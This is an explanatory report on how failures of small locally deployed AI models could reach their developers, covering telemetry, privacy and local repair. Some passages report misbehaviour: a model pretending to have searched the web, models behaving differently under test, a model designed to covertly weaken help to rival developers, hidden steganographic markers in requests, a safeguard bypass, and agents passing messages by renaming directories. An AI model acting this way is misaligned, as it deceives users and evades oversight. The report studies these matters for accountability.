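# Sharing failure data from small deployed AI models with large developers without central surveillance

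## Why failures of small deployed models rarely reach their developers

A small deployed model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is used on a phone, a laptop or one organisation's own server, and is light enough to run there. Typical uses are translation, transcription and document summarisation. The model's developer is the company that trained it. Large developers, such as Google and Alibaba, also train frontier models, which are the most capable models of their time. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the model, possibly after modifying it. Laws often call the operator the "deployer".

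A developer can look at every request to a model on its own servers, but usually doesn't learn about failures when the model runs on an operator's machine. Several proposals aim to get reports of these failures to developers. This is hard to do without central surveillance, where one body can read or trace the individual use of many operators and users.

"Small" has no agreed size, and for failure reporting a model's size matters less than where it runs. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models hosted by many companies, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set the limit at 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), as Mozilla.ai notes in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*. Apple's larger built-in model has 20 billion parameters, but it is kept in a computer's flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time, according to Simon (2026),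 in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*.

### What the developer can see

Hosting a model gives its developer several chances to catch a failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers: automated filters screen inputs and outputs, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for patterns that the real-time checks missed. These layers still miss a good deal. The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A model on someone else's machine has none of these layers unless the operator builds them, and what the developer can still see depends on how the model got there.

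Some models come with a device or a browser. Google's Gemini Nano runs on Android phones through a system service called AICore. Google promises in AICore's help text, reprinted in jetstream.blog's *オンデバイスAI「Android AICore(Gemini Nano)」とは?*, that sensitive information stays on the device and never goes to the cloud or to Google. Google wrote the operating system, so it could in principle collect telemetry, the usage data that software automatically sends to its maker. The barrier is its promise, and outsiders have trouble checking how far that promise reaches. When Chrome was found to have put a 4-gigabyte download, mostly Gemini Nano, on users' computers, SlashGear pointed out in *Chrome's 4GB AI Model Is Installed On Millions Of PCs* that users had no way of knowing whether any metadata went back to Google.

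Other companies can also stand between a built-in model and its developer. App makers will be able to call the next version, Gemini Nano 4, through Google's ML Kit toolkit (Android Developers, *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences*, 2026). A user who gets a bad answer will see a fault in the app and complain, if at all, to the app's maker. Apple developed its current models with Google, using the technologies behind Google's Gemini family, and runs them on its devices and its own servers (Charlton, *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*, 2026). A report of a failure on a Mac would presumably reach Apple before Google, if it reached either.

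People can also get small models by downloading open weights, which are model parameters that a developer publishes so that anyone can run the model without the developer's servers. The two smallest versions of Google's open-weight Gemma 4, for example, need a phone with only 6 or 8 gigabytes of memory, according to *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* (The Decoder). Gemini Nano 4 is based on the same two versions, so a single defect could appear both in a built-in feature that Google maintains and in downloaded copies that Google cannot trace.

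When someone downloads a model, its developer sees only a download count, which is a poor guide to how much the model is used. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that the count can be too low or too high. A company that downloads a model once and copies it to all its servers counts as one download, while bots and automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same file inflate the total, especially for small models. After the download, the developer receives no further information unless the operator chooses to send it.

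The third route runs through intermediaries, who modify a published model and pass it on, sometimes inside a product they sell. Many quantise the model, storing its parameters at lower numerical precision so that it takes up less space and runs on cheaper hardware. Others fine-tune it, training it further on data from one trade or language. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of download records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, attributes over 22% of recent downloads to organisations that repackage other people's models. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family on its site, and 180 to 210 more appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Constellation Research. CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, gives a figure about twice as high, at more than 300,000.

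Tracing a fault back along this route depends on documentation of which model was modified. Lambert and Brand identify a derivative by a tag on its Hugging Face page that names the parent model. Where nobody has documented a parent, *Economies of Open Intelligence* credits the downloads to whoever uploaded the modified version, so they cannot be traced any further back. A vendor who sells a modified model inside an office program does not have to list it anywhere. Even a developer who did hear of the fault would not know whether it came from the original training, the compression, the fine-tuning or the vendor's instructions to the model.

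### How much local use there is

Nobody knows how many small models are in use, but downloads, the best indication available, suggest there are many. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Models under 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of them. Other counts skew towards even smaller models. theCUBE Research attributes 83% of all-time downloads to models under one billion parameters, among repositories that declare a size, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* puts the median model downloaded in 2025 at 406 million. The latter study also includes classifiers and search tools, so Lambert and Brand's figure is the better guide to models that write text.

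Hugging Face's counts also leave out rival platforms, such as China's ModelScope, and models that come with a phone or a browser. Public numbers for the latter are vague. SlashGear, for example, says only that Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano has been on "millions of PCs" since 2024.

Statistics from hosted services are less reliable for small models than for large ones. OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz reported that small models' share of use was falling, but Mozilla.ai objected that their data covered only requests sent through OpenRouter. That objection is sound, because programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run small models on ordinary computers without sending traffic through OpenRouter. Mozilla.ai's further claim that small models are "widely deployed" in private settings is a guess, and its post promotes a Mozilla.ai product that logs local use.

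Lambert and Brand have firmer evidence that hosted use and downloads diverge. The leading family of open models on OpenRouter is DeepSeek, known for very large models. On Hugging Face, Qwen leads by a wide margin, and small models account for that margin. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models of 8 billion parameters or fewer drew 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six competing organisations combined. Lambert and Brand also find that downloads and hosted use follow broadly the same trends, so hosted statistics can show whose models are gaining ground, but not how many copies are running on private machines or how often those copies fail.

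### What one clinic sees and what 200 see

Suppose that 200 clinics each run the same small model on their own server to summarise 100 hospital letters a week, and that one summary in 2,000 omits a drug allergy recorded in the letter.

If a fault affects one letter in 2,000, a clinic that processes 100 letters a week can expect one fault about every 20 weeks. Together, 200 such clinics process 20,000 letters a week and can expect ten faults. In any week, a given clinic has about a 95% chance of having no faults ((1,999/2,000)¹⁰⁰), so about 190 of the 200 have nothing to report. The chance that all 200 have none is about 1 in 22,000.

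Pooling cases helps identify the cause of a fault as well as detect it sooner. Staff at a clinic that sees the fault once may blame a badly scanned letter. Finding the cause requires comparing several cases. Ten might show, for example, that every missing allergy was listed in a table at the bottom of the letter. A clinic on its own would need nearly four years to collect the ten cases that the group collects in a week.

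This assumes that staff notice every fault, which is optimistic because a missing line is hard to see. If they caught one omission in five, a lone clinic would notice the problem about once every 100 weeks, while the group would still notice it twice a week.

Pooling works only if someone knows that the cases are related. Suppose the clinics had bought their software from ten vendors, each with 20 clinics as customers and its own modified version of the same original model. Each vendor's customers would together see one fault a week, and no vendor would have reason to suspect the original model. The real market is closer to this than to 200 clinics running identical copies. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 total downloads, according to the company's spring report on the state of open source (Hugging Face, 2026). Few of those models are likely to have enough users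 for a rare fault to show a pattern.

### Deciding what to count

The clinics would also have to agree on what to count. If a patient falls ill from taking penicillin because the summary left out an allergy, that is an incident, an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. If a pharmacist catches the omission first, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The tendency to leave out allergies is a flaw, a reproducible defect in a model or system, whether or not it has caused an incident.

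Sidhu and colleagues show that official and academic definitions of an AI incident differ. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology likewise use "AI incident" for both harms and near harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires that harm follow, and the European Union's AI Act mostly does too, while California's law on frontier models includes a few kinds of event that precede any harm. The omission that the pharmacist caught could therefore go into the AI Incident Database, but it would not count as an incident under the OECD's definition.

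This matters more for small models than for most systems because their failures are thinly spread. Sidhu and colleagues list two unsolved problems, which are deciding whether a recurring failure is one incident or many and counting harm spread across separate deployments of the same model. The clinics face this difficulty. Someone who counts flaws finds one, someone who counts near misses may find ten a week, and someone who counts only harm may find none for months. Near misses are most of what the clinics could report, but AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them, as other high-risk fields routinely do.

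Inconsistent labels also make it harder to recognise repeated failures. Sidhu and colleagues observe that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently, since some schemes sort by cause and others by harm. One clinic might file the missing allergy as a summarising error and another as a medication risk, and a simple tally would count these as different failures.

### From a count to a full log

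Failure data means any record of incidents, near misses or flaws. These records vary greatly in how much information they contain, and five grades cover most of the range.

| Grade | What it would be in the clinics | What a developer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Ten summaries this week lacked an allergy | See that there is a problem and whether it is growing |
| Coded report | The same ten, sorted by model version, vendor and type of letter | Narrow down which version or setting is at fault |
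| Written description | "The allergy was in a table below the signature" | Form a theory of the cause |
| Test case | An invented letter that produces the same omission | Reproduce the fault and check that a repair works |
| Full log | The real letter, the instructions, the settings and the summary | Reconstruct what happened |

Each step down the table generally makes the failure easier to diagnose, but the last one exposes the patient's private information. Sidhu and colleagues argue that an investigator can't explain an incident without knowing how people used the system, what it did, and what had changed in its task or permissions. They write about AI systems in general, but the same applies in a clinic, where the most informative part of that context is the letter itself, which includes the patient's name, diagnosis and list of drugs.

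Research cited by Sidhu and colleagues has shown that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from pseudonymised or aggregated data, so removing names does not guarantee privacy. A clinic could instead share a test case with an invented letter, which exposes nobody, but someone has to study the real letter to work out what to imitate, and the clinic may have no one with the time or skill to do it.

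Proposals for dealing with this trade-off fall into six positions:

- Developers should monitor the use of their models directly, through telemetry from the machines that run them.
- Failure data should stay with whoever runs the model, because they can act on it and nobody else then needs to hold it.
- Operators should send statistics to the developer and leave the underlying records where they are.
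- Operators should report in confidence to a neutral body, meaning an organisation that is neither the developer, the operator nor the regulator that enforces the rules.
- The law should oblige companies to report, at least when the failure is serious.
- Users and independent researchers should be able to report what they find themselves, without waiting for an operator or a developer to act.

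## The case for developers monitoring use directly

The most direct remedy is to let developers monitor small models on other people's machines the way they monitor models on their own servers. Some failures appear only in real use, and some are spread so thinly across users that no single user could recognise a pattern. The developer also knows more than anyone else about the model's training. The evidence for monitoring comes from hosted models, because those are the ones developers can watch.

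### Failures that tests miss

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that answers had got worse. At first the company couldn't easily distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three infrastructure bugs. Anthropic's evaluations had missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also said, in a passage quoted in Willison's blog post *Anthropic*, that its privacy controls had limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

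Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Internal tests and the staff's own use of the product missed three faults, according to InfoQ (2026). After users complained, Anthropic traced the problems to three separate changes, Fortune (2026) reported.

Users could hardly have reported one fault in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which sometimes used a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this "calculator hacking" and put its rate in the later GPT-5.4 at 35.2 per 100,000 replies, or about one in 2,800. Someone who received 100 replies a week would see it about once every 28 weeks, and would probably take it for an ordinary search.

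Tests also look different from real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked a GPT-5.2 model to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations.

The argument that the developer knows the model best is weaker for small models than these cases suggest. Anthropic could trace its faults because it ran the whole system. The 2025 bugs were in its infrastructure, and InfoQ treats the 2026 faults as changes to the product around the model. In a clinic, those parts belong to the software vendor and the clinic, so the developer would know little beyond the weights.

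### Learning from users' reactions

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for failures that nobody has thought to test for. The method is based on the idea that people react, consciously or not, when a model fails to help them.

Reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsens. The conversations come from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A model then judges whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and supports its diagnosis with quotations. Finally, the models group the cases and summarise the common themes. They do all this without being told in advance which failures to expect.

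Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Sheahan doesn't give the rates, so they could be 2% and 1%, or 40% and 20%.

Her examples show why real use matters. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data and received code that deleted entire rows, with no backup. The user discovered the mistake only after running the code and losing the data. Another waited hours for work that ChatGPT had said it would do in the background, which it could not do. A third received the same follow-up question at the end of eight messages in a row, though the question looks harmless in any single reply.

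Sheahan checked the method in two ways. The grouped results for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 matched known differences between those models, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. This is reassuring, but known complaints are easier to find than unknown ones. She also compared the judges' severity scores, on a scale from 0 to 7, with human experts' labels. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, which did better than o1, both at rating severity and at finding real problems without false alarms. The test set contained a larger share of problems than ordinary traffic, so these results don't show how many false alarms the judges would raise in normal use.

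Sheahan concludes that even o1, released a year earlier, was not capable enough for this kind of audit. This favours monitoring by developers, who have the strongest judge models. A clinic would have to send its conversations elsewhere or use a weaker judge, though the gap may narrow as small models improve.

A harder problem is that most people don't visibly react when a model fails them. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and only 12% were plainly visible. The silent share fell to 50% in conversations with more than one exchange. Newer models given a sample of the same requests failed much less often, but most of their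 failures were still silent.

Sheahan's judges also read subtle changes in tone, so they should catch more than the 12% of failures that are plainly visible. But a doctor who reads a fluent summary with a missing allergy has no reason to be upset. Some users also react less often than others. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users of AI, compared with 22.1% among highly fluent ones. A developer who relied on reactions would learn mostly from people who already know how to challenge a model's answers.

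### Replaying real conversations

Stored conversations can also expose failures that drew no reaction. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Other models then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted the known kinds. After the new model's release, the team compared the rates predicted from these replies with the actual rates.

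When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the usual test was right 54% of the time and the replays were right 92% of the time. A replay would also have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out.

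For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, and it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues also point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

They then repeated the exercise with WildChat, whose users had agreed to the publication of their conversations in return for free access. Predictions based on OpenAI's private data were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those based on WildChat by 2.44. Private data therefore made the predictions more accurate, but old conversations from volunteers gave a usable estimate without anyone monitoring current users.

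### What full access still misses

Companies that host models monitor them with filters, slower classifiers and reviews of stored logs. They can also check who their customers are and enforce rules on use, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They also monitor the health of the service. One Microsoft monitor, for example, raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. Health monitors detect a service that has stopped answering and content filters detect forbidden text, but neither would detect a well-written summary that leaves out an allergy.

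This helps explain why people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which covers Microsoft's services from June 2020 to February 2024. An incident here is a fault in the service, whether or not it harmed anyone. The people who reported incidents included Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers.

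For Microsoft's other cloud services, the figure was 13.7%. Part of the difference arises because the AI services were less mature: 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other software. The kind of fault also matters. Of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in depth, 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a malfunctioning content filter, and users often identified these.

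*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a later Microsoft study, reports that monitors detected about 74% of 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025. This is more encouraging than the earlier figure, but the two don't show a trend because the later study leaves out less severe incidents. Its breakdown implies that only about five of the 156 involved invalid output. Most were timeouts, crashes and overloaded hardware, which machines detect well.

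Developers with full central access therefore still need reports from people. Microsoft controlled its own servers and still relied on people for more than a third of these incidents. Central access is more useful after someone has complained, when engineers need records to find the cause.

### Paying people to read transcripts

One response to the gaps in automated monitoring is to have people read far more of what models do. *A proposal for a highly effective AI safety org*, a forum post about frontier models, suggests an organisation that would pay large numbers of people to read anonymised transcripts. An automated monitor would first select about one in a thousand transcripts, and it would be set to miss as little as possible, even if that meant many false alarms.

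The author assumes that a frontier training run produces 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a month, of which the monitor would pass on 10 billion. One person can read about a million tokens a month attentively, or ten million with software. Reading the 10 billion would therefore take 1,000 people using software and cost $5 million a month. If one transcript in 10 million contains a serious incident and readers catch 15% of those, they would find about 15 a month, at roughly $330,000 each.

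These figures are optimistic. Reading ten million tokens a month would require reading nearly 800 words a minute throughout the working day, about three times normal reading speed, so readers would have to rely heavily on summaries. One commenter passed on an estimate by Claude Opus 5 that the true cost would be at least six times higher. Another recalled that agents in an OpenAI test had exchanged messages by renaming directories, and doubted that a reader would have known to look for that.

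Commenters also worried that readers would leak secrets about how companies train their models. The author proposes giving each reader only redacted snippets, so that nobody sees everything. This would work badly for the clinics. To spot a missing allergy, a reader must compare the summary with the original letter, so redaction would have to leave the patient's medical details in place.

### Extending monitoring to small models

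All of these methods require the developer to have conversations to study. For a small model that will run on someone else's machine, the developer could collect conversations by hosting the model before releasing it, building in telemetry, or making reports a condition of the licence.

Developers intrude least on operators when they host a model on their own servers for a few months, study how people use it, and then publish the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend this staged release because publication is irreversible. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after its April 2025 update proved excessively flattering, but it has no way to recall copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, though developers may practise it without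 saying so.

Early users of the hosted model would have to accept that the developer can see their requests, but later operators would not have to do anything. Nobody can switch off this monitoring during the trial, and it ends when people download the weights. Testers would need to summarise about 6,000 similar letters for a 95% chance that the clinics' fault occurs at least once, and few clinics would send real letters to a trial. The trial would also miss any fault that a vendor later introduces by quantising or fine-tuning the model. A large developer with a popular chat service could supplement the trial by replaying stored conversations through the small model, although people may use the small model quite differently from the chat service.

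Developers could also monitor use for longer by keeping part of the model on their own servers, which Casper and colleagues call split deployment. The operator's machine would then have to exchange data with the server at every step of generating text. This would slow the model down and rule out offline use, a common reason for running a small model.

Telemetry could continue after release, but the program that runs the model would have to send it, because a file of weights can't send anything by itself. Google controls that program for Gemini Nano, so it could switch telemetry on by default and decide whether users may switch it off. Someone who downloads Gemma can run it in a different program or block the program's internet connection. Casper and colleagues describe external safeguards, such as content filters, as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, and telemetry would be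 no harder to remove.

An operator that left telemetry on would need an internet connection, a legal basis for passing on other people's data, and someone to check what the software sends. It would have to trust the developer not to misuse the data. Clinics, banks and law firms would have the strongest reasons to opt out, so the developer would learn mainly about consumers. Hosted data can have the same bias. Williams and colleagues, for example, excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers and all traffic from other companies' software. Sending only statistics would ease the privacy problem but make faults harder for the developer to diagnose.

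Licence terms that require reporting would create the most work for operators, whose staff would have to notice a failure, decide whether it qualifies and write it up. An operator could evade the duty by doing nothing, and a developer who sees only a download count would not know whom to ask. Casper and colleagues mention statistical tests that can show whether two models share an origin, which could help to enforce licences. But the developer would first have to find the product and gain access to the model inside it. Watermarks, identifying marks built into a model, can become undetectable after quantisation or fine-tuning.

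A contract clause that requires failure reports would be more practical for vendors than for every clinic. A vendor that serves 20 clinics already receives their complaints and knows which model it modified, and a developer could make reporting a condition of a commercial agreement. But if anyone can download the model's weights, the vendor may never need to sign such an agreement.

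## The case for keeping failure data with whoever runs the model

Some operators would refuse to send failure reports even if a contract or an update made it easy. In their view, whoever runs a model should keep the records of its failures, repair what they can, and contact the developer only when they choose to. The reasons are privacy, the commercial value of the records, and distrust of what developers, governments and courts might later do with them.

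### Why operators would keep their records

People often run a model locally so that their data stays with them. *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (Linux Foundation, 2026) argues that open weights let organisations keep control of their data and own the value they create. A clinic that installed a local model to keep hospital letters in the building would gain little if it still sent the developer the letters the model got wrong. Those letters may also be unusually revealing, because a small model probably makes the most mistakes on long letters about complicated patients.

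The records are also worth money. In *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs*, Provos (2026) advises companies to store every request and response, along with any reasoning the model exposes. A company can fine-tune a model on the best of these. If it has a program that checks whether each answer was right, it can also use the scores for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Provos claims that a company with such an archive could switch to an open-weight model and recover most of the capability it had been renting. He offers no measurements to support this, and he recommends his own tool for collecting the records.

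Failures are valuable in such an archive because a corrected failure pairs something the model got wrong with the right answer. A vendor that serves 20 clinics might collect 50 missing-allergy cases a year, if staff noticed them all. The vendor could use them to make its product better than its rivals' products. If it sent them to the developer, every vendor that builds on the same model might get the improvement.

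### Who gains from pooled failures

A broader objection is that reporting would strengthen the few companies that already lead the industry. *Failure Modes of Public AI Data Flywheels*, a draft chapter about public collections of AI usage data, describes a loop in which use of a model produces data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more use. It warns that closed providers could take a public collection in bulk, "converting shared effort into private advantage with little reciprocity". The public project would still have to pay for moderation and governance.

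Reports sent straight to a developer would be even more one-sided, since nobody else could use them. The clinics would contribute staff time and patients' letters, and the developer could sell the resulting improvement back to them. The Linux Foundation argues more generally that competition keeps the benefits of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Provos argues that full ownership of a model includes owning "the data that improves it".

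The Linux Foundation is an interested party. It published its argument while joining an alliance with NVIDIA, after signing an open letter with Meta, Microsoft and other large companies that benefit when people use open models. It was defending open weights in general, and its argument doesn't settle whether operators should report failures.

Withholding reports may not weaken the leading companies much either. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that OpenAI has preserved tens of billions of ChatGPT logs. A small developer that only publishes weights has nothing comparable, so it would lose more than OpenAI if operators stayed silent. Requiring something in return for reports would address the complaint more directly. *Failure Modes of Public AI Data Flywheels* suggests reciprocity agreements and share-alike licences, under which anyone who builds on shared material must share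 the result on the same terms. A developer that received the clinics' cases might, for example, have to publish the repaired weights.

### When records serve another purpose

A developer could collect records to make a model safer and later use them for something else, or have to hand them over. A well-documented example is The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, filed in late 2023. In May 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, the court ordered OpenAI to keep all its chat logs so that the newspaper could investigate possible infringement. The order covered logs that "would otherwise be deleted" (*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025), so it overrode whatever OpenAI had told its users about deletion.

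OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep most of the logs it had already set aside. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

The next dispute was over how many logs the news organisations could see. Lee reports that they asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the 20 million and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Conversations that did not involve the plaintiffs' work were still relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original articles.

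Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but he found that the reduced sample, the removal of identifying information, and a protective order governing how the parties handle evidence protected it well enough. He distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. A court could make the same point about a clinic that sent failure reports to a developer, although the patients in those reports would have submitted nothing.

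In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, all from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). That July, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations (Moreno, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, 2026). OpenAI denied violating the preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). At the start of November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the central question of fair use (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

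These orders show that a developer's promise about how it will use records does not bind a judge, although they concerned ordinary chat logs and the court limited how the logs could be used. An archive of failure reports might attract more lawsuits than ordinary logs, because every item would document a mistake by the model. If operators kept the records, a judge could still order a clinic to produce them, but that order would expose only that clinic's letters, while an order against the developer could expose letters from all 200.

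The possibility of such an order can also drive away a developer's customers. Willison called the 2025 preservation order a massive competitive disadvantage for OpenAI, because companies that paid to use its models in their own software might move to a provider that could keep its promises to delete data.

### A hidden signal in Claude Code

Operators might also worry that a developer's software sends back more than they know about. In June 2026 a Reddit user found that Anthropic's Claude Code contained an undisclosed check for users with links to China. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that the check first appeared in version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, and that the release notes did not mention it.

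Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, examined the program and explained how the check worked. It ran only if the user had configured Claude Code to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's own, as resellers do and as some companies do with internal gateways. It then tested three things:

- whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi
- whether the address belonged to a listed domain, such as that of a Chinese company or a reseller
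- whether the address contained the name of a Chinese AI lab, such as DeepSeek

Claude Code encoded the results in a sentence that gives the model today's date. A Chinese time zone changed the hyphens in the date to slashes, and the two tests of the address selected one of four nearly identical apostrophes. Together, these made eight possible signals that a user would be unlikely to notice.

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called the check an experiment that the team had launched in March to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections and would remove the check in the next release. Anthropic had a real dispute behind this explanation. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that, in a letter Reuters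 saw in June, the company accused Alibaba of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 28.8 million exchanges.

On 8 July a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry warned that Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 contained a "backdoor" and could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without consent, according to Reuters' *China asks users to update Claude Code over 'backdoor' security risk* (2026). Thereallo's analysis supports a narrower claim, because the marker carried only the time zone and the type of server address. Thereallo thought the check was probably inactive for most users and was "not a malicious feature", but objected to the concealment. Anthropic could have used a documented telemetry field instead.

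This case matters for failure reporting because the same trick would work in any report that contains free text. A clinic manager could read every word of a report before sending it and still miss an altered apostrophe. The case does not show safety data being put to a new use, because Anthropic designed the check to enforce its rules. Claude Code also normally works with hosted models.

### Competition and enforcement

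Provos describes two further cases from June 2026, both about Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed in the model's release documentation that Fable 5 would give weaker help to people developing frontier language models, without telling them when it did so. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, it switched within days to passing such requests openly to another model. Provos calls the original design sabotage "in everything but intent". The design relied on Anthropic being able to see what customers were working on, including customers who might become competitors.

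For the other case, Provos cites reports by Axios and The Wall Street Journal that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive gave their findings to senior US officials. The government then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic found no practical way to comply except to disable both models for all customers. The government had lifted its ban on foreign access by 1 July, according to Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026).

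Amazon took its findings to officials itself, so nobody misused a confidential channel. But customers lost a product because someone had reported a flaw in it, and an operator that depends on a hosted model might hesitate to report the next one. An operator with its own copy of the weights has less to fear, because nobody else can switch that copy off.

### What remains after names are removed

Stein's ruling relied partly on the removal of identifying information. *Failure Modes of Public AI Data Flywheels* warns that seemingly harmless details can still reveal who someone is when combined. It treats it as an open question which redaction methods meaningfully reduce this risk in data that mix text with images or sound.

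A few such details can be enough to identify a clinic's patient. Suppose a clinic removes the names from one week's 100 letters, and a reader knows that a neighbour's letter is among them. Half the letters are about women, and the patients' ages are spread evenly over 50 years. If the reader knows only that the neighbour is a woman of 62, there is a 37% chance that no other letter fits. If the reader also knows she has a diagnosis shared by one patient in 20, the chance rises to 95%. When no other letter fits, the reader can learn everything else in hers.

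Mixing the letters from all 200 clinics and removing the clinics' names would help. About ten other letters would then match the neighbour's sex, age and diagnosis. But if the reader also knew a detail about the neighbour that is true of one patient in 20, the neighbour's letter would be the only match about 61% of the time.

These figures are accurate only if the details are unrelated, which they rarely are. An elderly patient with heart failure would be harder to single out than calculated, and a young patient with a rare disease would be easier.

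If the developer trains a model on the reports, the model may also memorise private details and later reproduce them for strangers. *Failure Modes of Public AI Data Flywheels* lists this risk too.

### Finding and repairing faults locally

Operators who keep their failure data need a way to act on it, and open weights let them examine and change the model themselves. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes vLLM-Hook, a free add-on for vLLM, a program that runs language models. The add-on lets users inspect and steer a model's internal operations while it runs.

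IBM's example is an imaginary bank that has customised IBM's Granite 4.1 model to help staff recommend the bank's products. In 1% of cases, the model names a rival's similar product instead. The bank would give vLLM-Hook examples of the error, and the tool would identify which connections inside the model seem to cause it. The tool could then apply a correction when the model runs. Irene Ko, one of the tool's developers, says this adds almost no overhead. The bank would not need to send IBM any of its data.

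IBM doesn't report how often such repairs succeed, or whether they damage the model's other abilities. A clinic whose model runs in another program, such as Ollama, would have to switch to vLLM to use the tool. Any clinic would also need someone with the skill to judge whether a repair had worked. Nobody could use the tool on a built-in model whose weights the developer keeps closed.

Simpler methods may be enough for many faults. Provos points out that an operator can keep the exact version of an open-weight model that it has tested for as long as it likes, so an update can't introduce a new fault without warning. The clinic also has the patient's record, which the developer lacks. An ordinary program could compare each summary with the allergies in that record and alert staff to any mismatch. This would catch the first missing allergy, without needing to collect more cases or understand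 the cause.

The main objection is that an isolated operator may never recognise a rare fault as a pattern. A clinic would collect ten examples of an error as common as the bank's in about ten weeks, but it would need nearly four years to collect ten examples of missing allergies. Until then it would have very little data to use with vLLM-Hook.

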